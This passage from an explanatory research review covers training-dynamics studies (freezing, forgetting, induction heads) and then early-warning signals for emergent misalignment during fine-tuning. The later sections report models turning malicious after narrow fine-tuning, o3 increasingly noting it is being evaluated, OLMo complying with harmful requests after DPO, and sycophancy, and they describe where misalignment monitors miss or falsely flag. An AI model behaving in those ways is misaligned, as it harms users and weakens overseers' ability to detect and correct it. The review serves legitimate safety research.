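None of the experiments meets all these conditions. The random controls in Xu's removal study and the earlier curvature study matched the number of directions, but not how much of the gradient those directions contained. A better control would remove an equally large part of the gradient along other directions. The norm experiments from June come closest, because they tested several levels with many seeds and extended training when networks seemed to have failed.

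The number of seeds matters most when the effect is small. Three runs are enough to notice that an intervention stops a network from grokking when it otherwise does so reliably, but too few to detect a change of a few hundred steps when ordinary runs of the same task can differ by that much, as the wide interval for shrinking the weights shows.

The experiments restricted directions, the norm or the activations. None froze a single head whose own gradient had predicted the network's behaviour, which is what happens in the invented case. Xu's restriction of attention is the closest, but it covered every head at once. If the network can grok with so little directed learning in any head, it probably doesn't need any one head to learn. But some heads may still have to pass information between the two input numbers, even with random weights.

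### From modular arithmetic to larger models

Most of these results come from networks with a few hundred thousand parameters or fewer, and the largest network in the intervention experiments had about 1.5 million. One author wrote all the spectral-edge and curvature papers, and overlapping teams wrote the papers on norms and entropy. The main findings therefore need independent replication.

Some of the findings also depend on features that larger models may not share. The effect of the norm was much weaker with layer normalisation, which many transformers use. The removal study used a task that is unusually simple for attention, because the network always receives two numbers and always needs both. To copy repeated text, by contrast, a head has to find the relevant earlier token among many. Dong and colleagues' networks could learn such a task with frozen query and key weights, but only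 if attention could still respond to the input. The conclusion that attention hardly needs to learn is therefore much less likely to hold for copying than for modular arithmetic.

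## Evidence from language models during training

Researchers have also run freezing experiments on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Some of these are about forgetting, in which a model trained on new text gets worse at predicting the kinds of text it learned earlier. Forgetting suits this method because it appears within a short training run and researchers can measure it as a rise in loss.

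### Which parameters cause forgetting

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained six pretrained models on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much their loss rose on English and code. They then repeated the training, freezing a different group of parameters each time. A group's causal share is the fraction of the forgetting that freezing it prevents:

causal share = 1 − forgetting with the group frozen ÷ forgetting in ordinary training

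If ordinary training raises the loss on old text by 0.60 and training with the group frozen raises it by 0.42, the causal share is 30%.

The groups came from the input embeddings, the output embeddings and the rest of the network, called the body. An output embedding is a list of numbers for one token, which the model compares with its final activations to score how likely that token is to come next. Han and colleagues also divided each kind of parameter into bands according to Adam's running estimate of gradient size.

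In five of the six models, freezing the output-embedding parameters with the smallest gradients prevented 31–51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as without freezing. Freezing parameters with equally small gradients prevented at most 1.4% of the forgetting in the input embeddings and 2.7% in the body. But 74–86% of the output embeddings' parameters had gradients this small, compared with only about 1% of the body's, so the comparison was unfair. Han and colleagues therefore also froze equal numbers of parameters in each part of the model, starting with those that had the smallest gradients.

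| Model | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0% | Shared with output | 12.3% |

The output embeddings had the largest causal share in every row, so the number of frozen parameters doesn't explain the result. The sixth model, Pythia-160M, forgot so much at its usual learning rate that freezing its output embeddings didn't help. At a lower learning rate, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients prevented 68.8% of the forgetting.

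Small gradients can do this much damage because of how Adam uses them. When a token is not the correct next token, the gradient for its output embedding is

probability the model gave the token × final activations

Many English tokens almost never appear in Korean text. At nearly every step, training pushes their scores down slightly, and nothing pushes them back up. Suppose the model gives such a token a probability of one in a million and one of its final activations is 0.5. The gradient for the weight connecting that activation to the token's score is 0.0000005. With a learning rate of 0.0001, plain gradient descent would barely move the weight. Adam divides by the gradient's usual size, so it moves the weight by about 0.0001, two million times as far, as long as the gradient keeps the same sign.

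Adam also adds a small constant, ε, to the number it divides by. In this example, the default value of 0.00000001 leaves the step at 98% of its full size, whereas a value of 0.0001 reduces it to about 0.5%. Han and colleagues raised ε only for the output embeddings, in models with up to 12 billion parameters. This prevented 39–68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, without reducing what the models learned. This second intervention supports their explanation because it targets the steps that Adam enlarges.

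Editing the output embeddings after ordinary training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. The rest of the network may have adapted to the changed embeddings by then, in which case restoring them would not undo the damage. An experiment that repairs a component in the finished network could therefore greatly underestimate how much the component's movement mattered during training.

Gradient size was a better guide to new learning. Freezing a band of body parameters with larger gradients reduced the improvement on Korean by between 8.8% and 40.7%, counting the band with the larger effect in each model. However, about 99% of the body's parameters lie above the lowest band, so the number of frozen parameters may explain part of this reduction.

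A group's causal share also depends on what else can change. Han and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models on instructions in Korean. Slowing updates to the output embeddings that had small gradients prevented about 30% of the forgetting, but freezing all the output embeddings prevented none. This is surprising, since freezing them all also stops the harmful movement. Perhaps the rest of the network then had to change more to learn Korean, as *b* does in the two-weight network when *a* is frozen, causing forgetting elsewhere. Freezing attention prevented 43% of the forgetting in one of these models and 30% in the other while barely reducing learning, so the output embeddings may not be the only weights that matter for forgetting.

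For a given model, Han and colleagues could rank kinds of new text by their risk of causing forgetting, before any training on them, by counting tokens. They measured how often the correct next token in the old text was one that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For Pythia-1.4B, this share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. After training, the loss on old text rose by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.51 respectively. The ranking was also correct for the two other models they tested, although three kinds of text are a small sample. The count didn't predict the amount of forgetting well across different models.

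### Frozen weights with changing inputs

A component's output can change during training even when its weights are frozen, because its input can change. For example, a neuron with a frozen weight of 2 outputs 6 when its input is 3. If training changes an earlier layer so that the same text now gives an input of 4, the neuron outputs 8. The frozen head in the invented case could have acquired a new function this way.

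Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, tested how much this input drift matters. Aguilar took a small image classifier that already recognised 20 kinds of object and trained it to recognise digits while keeping a core of its neurons frozen. In one version, Aguilar also cut every connection from trainable neurons into the core, so that training could no longer change the core's inputs. With 70% of the neurons frozen and these connections cut, the network kept 57.3% accuracy on the old task, compared with 32.6% when the whole network was trained at a much lower learning rate.

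Aguilar chose the core for how much its neurons contributed to the network. When the connections remained, this core preserved less of the old skill than a randomly chosen core of the same size. Cutting connections also does harm. With only 40% of the neurons frozen, the isolated core kept 18.5%, less than the network trained slowly without freezing.

Isolating part of a transformer is harder because its components all read from and add to the residual stream. Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to the language model Qwen3-1.7B, then tested how well it still answered three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives its accuracy on whichever set it did worst on. Guessing would score about 0.25.

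| What Aguilar froze | Accuracy on the worst set |
|---|---|
| Nothing, before fine-tuning | 0.577 |
| Nothing, after fine-tuning | 0.263 |
| All attention weights | 0.356 |
| Attention and 35% of MLP weights, chosen at random | 0.426 |
| Attention and 35% of MLP weights, chosen by expected drift | 0.502 |
| Attention and 35% of MLP weights, chosen by squared gradient | 0.511 |

The model recalled about 99% of the new facts under every freezing policy. Freezing attention alone left most of the damage in place, since training could still change the MLP layers and the inputs attention received from them. The learning rate was high enough to cause severe forgetting, so fine-tuning at a lower rate would probably show smaller differences between policies.

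The expected-drift score estimates how much changing a weight would disturb later calculations, based on the size of the weight's input and how strongly its output affects those calculations. It doesn't require gradients, but the average squared gradient did about as well. Gradients can therefore help researchers choose which weights to protect, even though they can't show whether the network needs a component.

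A ranking by gradient can also go out of date. When Aguilar reselected weights by gradient after 40 epochs (passes through the training data), the old and new sets shared only 47–55% of their combined weights, compared with about 75% for expected drift. In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing weights by their initial gradients preserved less accuracy after 160 epochs than choosing them by expected drift. Recalculating the gradient ranking every 20 epochs made the two methods' results too close to distinguish.

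### Whether the layers that change most matter most

Developers often freeze a model's early layers during fine-tuning because they assume later layers change more. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this assumption in 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa recorded each model's activations on 290 inputs at seven depths, before and after fine-tuning. At each depth, Billa rotated one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible and used the remaining difference as the measure of change. A line fitted to the seven values has a positive slope if change increases towards the output.

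The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs. But later layers tend to receive larger updates, and these runs used layer-wise learning-rate decay, which normally gives earlier layers smaller learning rates. To remove this difference in update size, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each step to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights, without changing the update's direction.

With equal steps, the slope stayed positive in 13 of 20 combinations of model and training objective, although one of these slopes was only 0.018. It stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations for models in which attention passes its output to the MLP layer, but in only three of eight for models in which the two run in parallel. For example, in training to predict the next token, equal steps raised the slope from 0.21 to 0.30 in OPT-125M, which has the first design, but lowered it from 0.13 to zero in Pythia-160M,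 which has the parallel design. Unequal steps therefore explained the whole pattern in Pythia-160M. The two designs differed less at about 1.3 billion parameters, where both kept a positive slope on next-token prediction.

Even with equal steps, a positive slope doesn't show that the later layers' own weights contributed more to the change. Activations at a late layer reflect changes in all the earlier layers, so change can accumulate with depth. A frozen late layer could show a large change for the same reason as Aguilar's frozen neurons.

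The amount of change also doesn't show which layers are needed for the new behaviour. In GPT-2, the final layer accounted for 99% of the total change across the measured depths, compared with 42% in BERT. If the amount of change were a good measure of how much a layer is needed, GPT-2 should learn almost as well when only its final layer is trained. Billa's measurements don't test this prediction. Testing it requires freezing layers and comparing what the model learns, as Han and colleagues did for their parameter groups.

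### Heads that change roles during pretraining

Pretraining lasts much longer than fine-tuning, so a component has more time to gain or lose a role. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu looked for induction heads at successive checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, in text containing "A B" and later "A", its attention from the second "A" to "B" was at least 50 times a baseline.

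All three models had induction heads early in training and still had some at the end, but they were not all the same heads. Of the heads that qualified as induction heads either when induction first appeared or at the end of training, only about a third qualified at both times. In OLMo, this was because more heads became induction heads. In the other two models, some of the strongest early heads also stopped showing the induction pattern.

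Xu then ablated the heads that had lost the pattern. When induction first appeared in Pythia, removing three of these heads lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, removing them raised accuracy by 0.3 points, no different from removing random heads in the same layers. All three had become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token whatever the text contains.

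In OLMoE, one head's attention to "B" fell from 156 times the baseline to about the baseline, but removing the head at the end of training still lowered performance by 3.1 points. The head had begun to attend to the earlier "A" instead. Xu argues that finding the earlier occurrence is a step in the same copying process, so the head had changed roles within the circuit. Another OLMoE head that lost the induction pattern became an attention sink, and removing it lowered performance by only 0.3 points.

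The search for induction heads tested only for attention to "B", so it missed the first of these OLMoE heads. It also missed a head that had attended to the earlier "A" throughout training and had never been an induction head. Removing that head lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. These losses are large relative to the final models' accuracy of 4–5% on this artificial test, but such low accuracy also makes individual results noisy. Only one model had heads that kept a causal role in this way, and Xu had one training run of each model, so the link between a head's new pattern and its continued importance is tentative.

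The same study shows why an early signal from a head may not predict whether the finished model needs that head. Xu measured how varied each head's output was across inputs. In Pythia's strongest induction head, this measure rose about tenfold between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, before the head first qualified as an induction head at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. But the measure also rose in heads that later lost the induction pattern, and fell as they lost it.

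A head's effect can even reverse during training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, followed how Pythia 1B learned to match opening and closing brackets. They measured the margin between the scores of the correct closing bracket and an incorrect one. The table shows how far this margin fell when they zeroed the output of one of three heads in layer 7. A negative number means removing the head increased the margin.

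| Head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 2 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Head 4 | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Head 5 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

Heads 4 and 5 both helped early and appeared to hurt by step 32,000, but their effects were close to zero by the final checkpoint. Head 4's effect changed sign more than once. Head 2 still helped at the end. The negative values may partly be a side effect of zero ablation, as in Rushing and Nanda's tests. Repeating the test with each head's output replaced by its average instead of zero would help show whether the heads really came to work against the correct answer.

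Redundancy also changed during training. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads in the first layer lowered the margin by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. The remaining heads could compensate for a missing one at that point, or later components did so through self-repair. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the separate effects added up to 1.33, so single ablations accounted for most of the group's effect. A null result from removing one head at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at another.

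### Gradients over the same checkpoints

Ji and colleagues also tested whether gradients track the formation of a feature. They used a probe to measure how well the model represented the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, and compared the probe's accuracy with the size of each component's gradient at all 154 checkpoints. The median rank correlation over 144 components was 0.27, and it fell to −0.01 after they removed the general trend over training.

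So gradient size and the feature both tended to change as training progressed, but the gradient of a typical component didn't track the feature beyond that trend. The gradients of a few components could still have done so without affecting the median. The comparison also used gradient and feature values from the same checkpoint, so it doesn't test whether a gradient can rise before the feature changes.

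A related measure tracked the effect of ablation better. Ji and colleagues estimated how much small random changes to a component's weights would alter the model's predictions. When this sensitivity rose or fell between checkpoints, the effect of ablating the component tended to move the same way, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when they compared a component's sensitivity with the typical ablation effect across the whole model. Most of the relationship therefore came from changes that many components shared.

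Combining weights from different checkpoints showed where the changes in sensitivity came from. Changes in a component's own weights accounted for only 21%, changes in earlier parts of the network for 35%, and changes elsewhere, mostly in later layers, for 44%. A component can therefore become more sensitive mainly because the network around it has changed, just as its gradient can grow when its inputs or error signals change.

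Ji and colleagues matched the effect of ablation much more closely when they slightly scaled a component's whole output instead of changing its weights. The curvature of this response, meaning how quickly the effect grows as the scaling increases, had a median correlation of 0.98 with the effect of setting the output to zero.

The two-weight network suggests why curvature can work when an ordinary gradient doesn't. Once training has finished, changing *a* by a fraction g of its value raises the loss by ½g²*a*², and this formula still holds exactly at g = −1, which is ablation. Real networks don't follow such a simple formula, but the high correlation suggests that the effects of small changes to an output can be a good guide to the effect of removing it. The measure captures how far predictions move in either direction, so it can't distinguish a head that helps from one that hurts. It also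 applies only to the current checkpoint and doesn't show what the model will learn next.

### An early change that grammar depended on

In BERT, by contrast, a later grammatical ability did depend on an earlier internal change. That change was the development of syntactic attention, in which attention heads link grammatically related words. In "build ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to "ugly" while another links it to "build". Chen and colleagues measured syntactic attention by testing how well attention predicted which word each word depends on grammatically. They measured grammatical ability by testing whether the model preferred correct sentences to similar incorrect ones.

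Syntactic attention rose, and grammar then improved, during a steep fall in the loss that lasted 20,000–30,000 steps. Yet when Chen and colleagues compared finished models from different random seeds, those with stronger syntactic attention did not tend to have better language ability. This comparison alone would have suggested that syntactic attention was unimportant. Perhaps the models need only a certain amount of it, and they develop enough in every ordinary run.

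To test whether it was necessary, they changed the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ gives the penalty that blocked the improvement in grammar, while a negative λ encourages syntactic attention.

Encouraging syntactic attention improved the loss early in training but made the model worse later. Discouraging it allowed a different improvement to begin earlier, at about step 6,000, and for a while the model trained this way had a lower loss than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as competition between syntactic attention and another useful strategy.

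They tested that idea by penalising syntactic attention for only part of training. When they removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the model outperformed an ordinary one, even well after both had acquired grammar, but the advantage was no longer significant with further training. Keeping the penalty until after the alternative strategy had appeared damaged performance and prevented syntactic attention from forming properly later.

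The penalty applied to every head, so it discouraged the model from moving any information between related words, which almost any method of handling grammar would need to do. It also raised the final loss, so the grammar may have been poor partly because the model was weaker overall. An equal penalty on attention between unrelated words would help to separate these effects, much as Han and colleagues' matched groups separated the effect of where the frozen parameters were from the effect of how many there were.

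The 2026 studies also show that a model can still need a function after it stops needing the heads that first performed it. Chen and colleagues' attention score uses the best head for each grammatical relation, so it could stay high while one head replaced another. Xu found this kind of replacement among induction heads, and the finished model no longer needed some of the early ones. Researchers don't know whether BERT's syntactic heads are replaced in the same way. To find out, they could identify the heads when syntactic attention appears, then ablate them at later checkpoints.

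## Warning signals during fine-tuning

Some side effects of fine-tuning are harder to notice than forgetting. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on intentionally insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

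*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that training on bad advice can also make a model misbehave on unrelated requests. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice did not cause this. The paper proposes that a model learns many personas during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes a malicious one more active because this helps the model predict the advice.

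An early warning could let developers stop fine-tuning before a model starts to misbehave. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes six fine-tuning runs that ended in emergent misalignment. By the last checkpoint before the misbehaviour appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the intended task. The experimenters found these checkpoints by testing the models' behaviour throughout training, which is expensive. Such tests can also miss rare misbehaviour, and models may recognise that they are being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. Developers would therefore like a warning signal from inside the network.

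### A spike in the gradient

Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment with a very small LoRA adapter. LoRA freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the smallest version, rank 1, this addition responds to a single direction in the activations and changes the output along a single direction. Turner and colleagues reported that near the point where the model became misaligned, the size of the gradient spiked and the adapter's weights sharply changed direction.

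This was only an observation, so it could not show that the spike contributed to the misalignment. A spike near the onset also gives little advance warning.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same signal in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned, but the only clear spike they saw in the gradient was near step 200, and they consider it spurious.

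The gradient also spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, when the training dataset changed. The new data at step 700 was safe and the model soon became better aligned, so a monitor that treated every spike as a warning would have raised a false alarm.

They also measured how sharply the adapter's weights changed direction during training. At each step, they took the cosine between the direction back to the weights five steps earlier and the direction forward to the weights five steps later. It is −1 if the weights move in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle and 1 if they reverse. The cosine spiked near step 200 in the first phase but not when the model trained on risky advice again. It rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

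The two studies are not directly comparable. Rao and colleagues' gradient curve comes from rank-32 adapters throughout the model, which can change the model in far more ways than a rank-1 adapter. The turn near step 200 did occur with a rank-1 adapter, but Rao and colleagues compare it with misalignment scores from the larger adapters. Their results show that a model can become misaligned without a clear gradient spike, but not whether the spike would recur in the original set-up.

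Rao and colleagues did not intervene on the gradient, and they mention no such test by Turner and colleagues. A simple test would cap the gradient at its usual size during the spike and, as a control, apply an equal cap at another time. If the model still became misaligned at the same point in training, the spike would predict misalignment without being needed for the model to acquire it.

The behaviour itself may also depend on incidental features of the data. At first, a few safe examples seemed to make the model resistant to further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

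### Removing and reversing part of the gradient

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, intervened on a gradient signal, although not on its overall size. They first found Qwen2.5-7B's "evil" persona vector, the difference between the model's average activations on evil answers and on harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the model on malicious answers that gave it this persona, and measured whether the gradient with respect to the activations pushed the model along the vector. At the start of training it did so slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0122.

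During training, researchers removed the gradient's component along the evil persona direction at every layer, or forced it to point towards or away from the evil persona. A language model then rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Direction changed | Ordinary training | Component removed | Forced away | Forced towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
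| Evil | Evil persona | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| Evil | Random | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Normal | Evil persona | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 |

The model didn't need the gradient component to acquire the trait, since removing it made almost no difference. Yet forcing the component to point in a chosen direction could prevent the trait or create it from harmless data. An experimenter could therefore call the component surface-level or structural, depending on whether they only removed it or only reversed it.

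The difference may arise partly because the push towards evil disappeared in the ordinary run as the model acquired the trait, whereas the forced push continued. On evil data, forcing the model towards the persona also lowered the coherence of its answers from 89.4 to 31.0, and more than one epoch of forcing in either direction made the model incoherent.

The gradient was still useful for forecasting. Grant and colleagues studied a defence called preventative steering, which adds a persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Before training, they calculated that adding the evil vector would turn the gradient away from evil and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), while adding the sycophancy vector would turn it away only from sycophancy. The training results matched these predictions. The evil vector lowered the evil score from 91.7 to 44.5 and,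 at a higher strength, the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2. The sycophancy vector left the evil score at 81.4 even at that higher strength.

But the forecast failed for hallucination, in which a model makes up facts. The gradient turned strongly away from that trait, yet steering lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Across the traits and models tested, the size of the gradient shift did not predict how well the defence worked.

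### Tracking traits in the activations

A monitor can also measure how fine-tuning changes a model's activations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each one, they gave the original model instructions to show the trait or its opposite, and used the difference in average activations as the trait's direction. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated

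drift in a trait = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · trait direction

The dot product measures how far the activations have moved along that direction. A statistical model used the seven drifts to estimate the percentage of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm if the estimate exceeded 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the monitor on four models with 7–9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They calibrated it on four datasets and tested it on three others, which gave 468 checkpoints from 36 runs. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints that exceeded the threshold (1.8%) and raised a false alarm at 5 of the other 251 (2.0%).

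The monitor gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became misaligned, it raised its first alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. This is partly because Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to estimate the current rate of misalignment, not the future rate. Their scoring also counts an early alarm as a mistake. All five false alarms came from runs that later became misaligned, so they were correct as forecasts about the whole run.

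Simpler measurements did worse. A monitor based on the training loss missed 47.0% of the misaligned checkpoints, and one based on the overall size of the adapter's weight change missed 50.2%. Measuring the weight change separately in each layer reduced the miss rate to 17.1% and gave false alarms on 10.8% of the safe checkpoints.

To test whether the monitor would react to any large change in activations, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, safe training moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor falsely flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the misaligned ones. This control is stronger than the safe runs in the main test, which barely moved the activations.

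The calibration did not always transfer. When the team trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA adapter, the monitor missed about 22% of the misaligned checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model it missed all of them, and recalibration reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

Nghiem and colleagues added the trait directions to the models' activations only to choose the layer where this most affected the models' answers. They did not prevent the drift during training to see whether misalignment still appeared. Grant and colleagues' results suggest that such a test would have to do more than remove the gradient along each direction, because a model can acquire a trait without that gradient.

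*Emergent Misalignment*, a conference paper, found a signal in the models' behaviour that gave a longer warning. In Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on flawed medical data, hallucinations increased about 18–22 checkpoints before malicious behaviour did. With flawed mathematical data, hallucinations also increased but malicious behaviour did not follow, so the signal would have been a false alarm. The abstract reports no intervention on hallucination.

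### Choosing which features to watch

Researchers can search for features that changed during fine-tuning instead of choosing traits in advance. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few features from a long list, in this case 2.1 million. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased in misaligned versions of GPT-4o, then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction in the activations.

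The feature with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. By the definitions used here, the feature is a structural signal for the finished models.

The toxic persona feature also responded to a smaller share of bad data than the misalignment test did. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature became more active with only 5% bad data, when the test still gave 0% misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each mixture was a separate training run, so the result doesn't show that the feature gives early warning within a run. The run with 5% bad data did not become misaligned on the test, so an alarm there would have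 been false if its purpose was to forecast failure on that test.

The size of a feature's increase poorly predicted its steering effect. Of the ten features with the strongest steering effects, the toxic persona feature ranked tenth by increase, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore tried another way of selecting features at OpenAI. Attribution uses a gradient to estimate how much the loss on a given answer would rise if a feature returned to its average activity:

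estimated rise in loss = −gradient along the feature × (activity now − average activity)

Suppose raising a feature's activity by 1 lowers the loss on a misaligned answer by 0.2, so the gradient is −0.2. If the activity is 3 above average, the feature's attribution is 0.6, so it seems to have made the answer more likely. A feature with the same gradient but average activity has an attribution of zero, as does a feature whose activity has increased greatly but has no effect on the answer.

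One experiment used a model that was misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. For prompts that led to both aligned and misaligned answers, each feature's attribution for the aligned answer was subtracted from its attribution for the misaligned one. The experiment averaged these differences over 35 pairs and selected the 100 features with the largest averages. For comparison, it also selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between this model and an aligned one.

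Steering with the features selected by attribution changed misalignment more on average. A larger number of these features could also make an aligned model misbehave or reduce misbehaviour in the misaligned one. The same was true in a second experiment, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. A feature associated with provocative language had the strongest effect in both experiments. Adding it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%.

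A monitor that tracks whichever features changed most could therefore be tracking many features that the misbehaviour doesn't depend on. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect this problem to be worse after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once. Attribution is still a first-order estimate, with the weaknesses found by Edin et al. and others, so steering is needed to confirm the candidate features. The method also requires examples of the misbehaviour, so it can be used to choose features for monitoring later runs but can't give the first warning.

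### Retraining without the suspect data

Steering tests a feature in a finished model. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) instead tested whether training examples flagged by a probe caused a harmful behaviour.

One study examined OLMo 2 7B, whose developers have released its training data and checkpoints. One stage of its training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to teach the model to favour the accepted answer over the rejected one. Before DPO, OLMo almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it sometimes complied if the request included a harmless instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. It complied in 7.63% of its answers to 120 such requests. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic case than most experiments on emergent misalignment.

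To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 requests that the model had refused before DPO but sometimes complied with afterwards. They ran the refusals and the compliant answers through the earlier checkpoint and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction from refusal towards compliance. For each of the 378,341 training pairs, they calculated a similar difference between the accepted and rejected answers, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe's direction.

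Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web account of the same study, describes the five top-ranked pairs. All five contain crude or explicit requests. In each, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused, so training on these pairs would teach the model to comply.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint. They compared the probe with random removal, a gradient-based estimate of each pair's influence, and a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The table shows how often the retrained models complied with harmful requests.

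| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradient-based estimate | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the behaviour by 63% without clearly lowering scores on tests of mathematics or following instructions. The probe did best when the team removed this many pairs, but the gradient-based estimate and the judge did better when it removed only 3,000. Small differences may be due to chance, since the results for random removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%.

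Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour further, to 1.66%, which is 78% below the original rate. Swapping them in 30,000 random pairs also reduced it, to 4.96%, so part of the effect came from swapping labels regardless of which pairs were chosen. The model's score on a mathematics test fell by about four points.

Retraining is a strong test because it changes the proposed cause and lets the rest of the network adapt. Removing the flagged pairs had a much larger effect than removing random ones, so those pairs contributed to the behaviour. This result doesn't establish that the model produces the behaviour by using the probe's direction, because a ranking can find the responsible data without identifying any internal cause. The toxicity judge had no access to the model's activations, yet removing 3,000 of the pairs it ranked highest cut the behaviour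 by 54%.

Xiao and Aranguri also added the direction to the activations of the model before DPO. Compliance rose from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction, but hardly changed on requests without one. Adding enough of the direction can therefore produce the behaviour. To test whether the model needs the direction after DPO, they could remove it from that model, with the safeguards against hidden copies that Jiang's results make necessary. They could also repeat DPO on the full data while preventing the activations from moving along the direction. If the behaviour still appeared, the direction would be useful for labelling the data but would not be a necessary part of the mechanism.

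### How the signals compare

None of these studies both finds a consistent lead time, measured in training steps, and intervenes on the signal itself. Unlike the others, the probe for training data needs a model that already misbehaves, but it can then flag data before the next run.

| Signal | What it was used to predict | How early | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike in gradient size | Onset of emergent misalignment | Near the onset for Turner and colleagues; no clear spike for Rao and colleagues | None reported |
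| Gradient along a persona vector | Whether a defence would prevent a trait | Before fine-tuning, with exceptions | Grant and colleagues removed it with little effect; forcing its direction prevented or created the trait |
| Drift along seven trait directions | Present rate of misalignment | Median lead of zero steps | Nghiem and colleagues did not intervene on the drift |
| Increase in hallucination | Malicious behaviour | 18–22 checkpoints in medicine; false alarm in mathematics | None reported |
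| Toxic persona feature | Misalignment in runs with more bad data | At 5% bad data, compared with 25–75% for the behaviour | Wang and colleagues steered with it and changed misalignment in both directions |
| Probe for training examples | Which data caused harmful compliance | After one training run, before the next | Xiao and Aranguri retrained without the flagged data and cut the behaviour by 63% |

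## Monitors that read a model's internal activity

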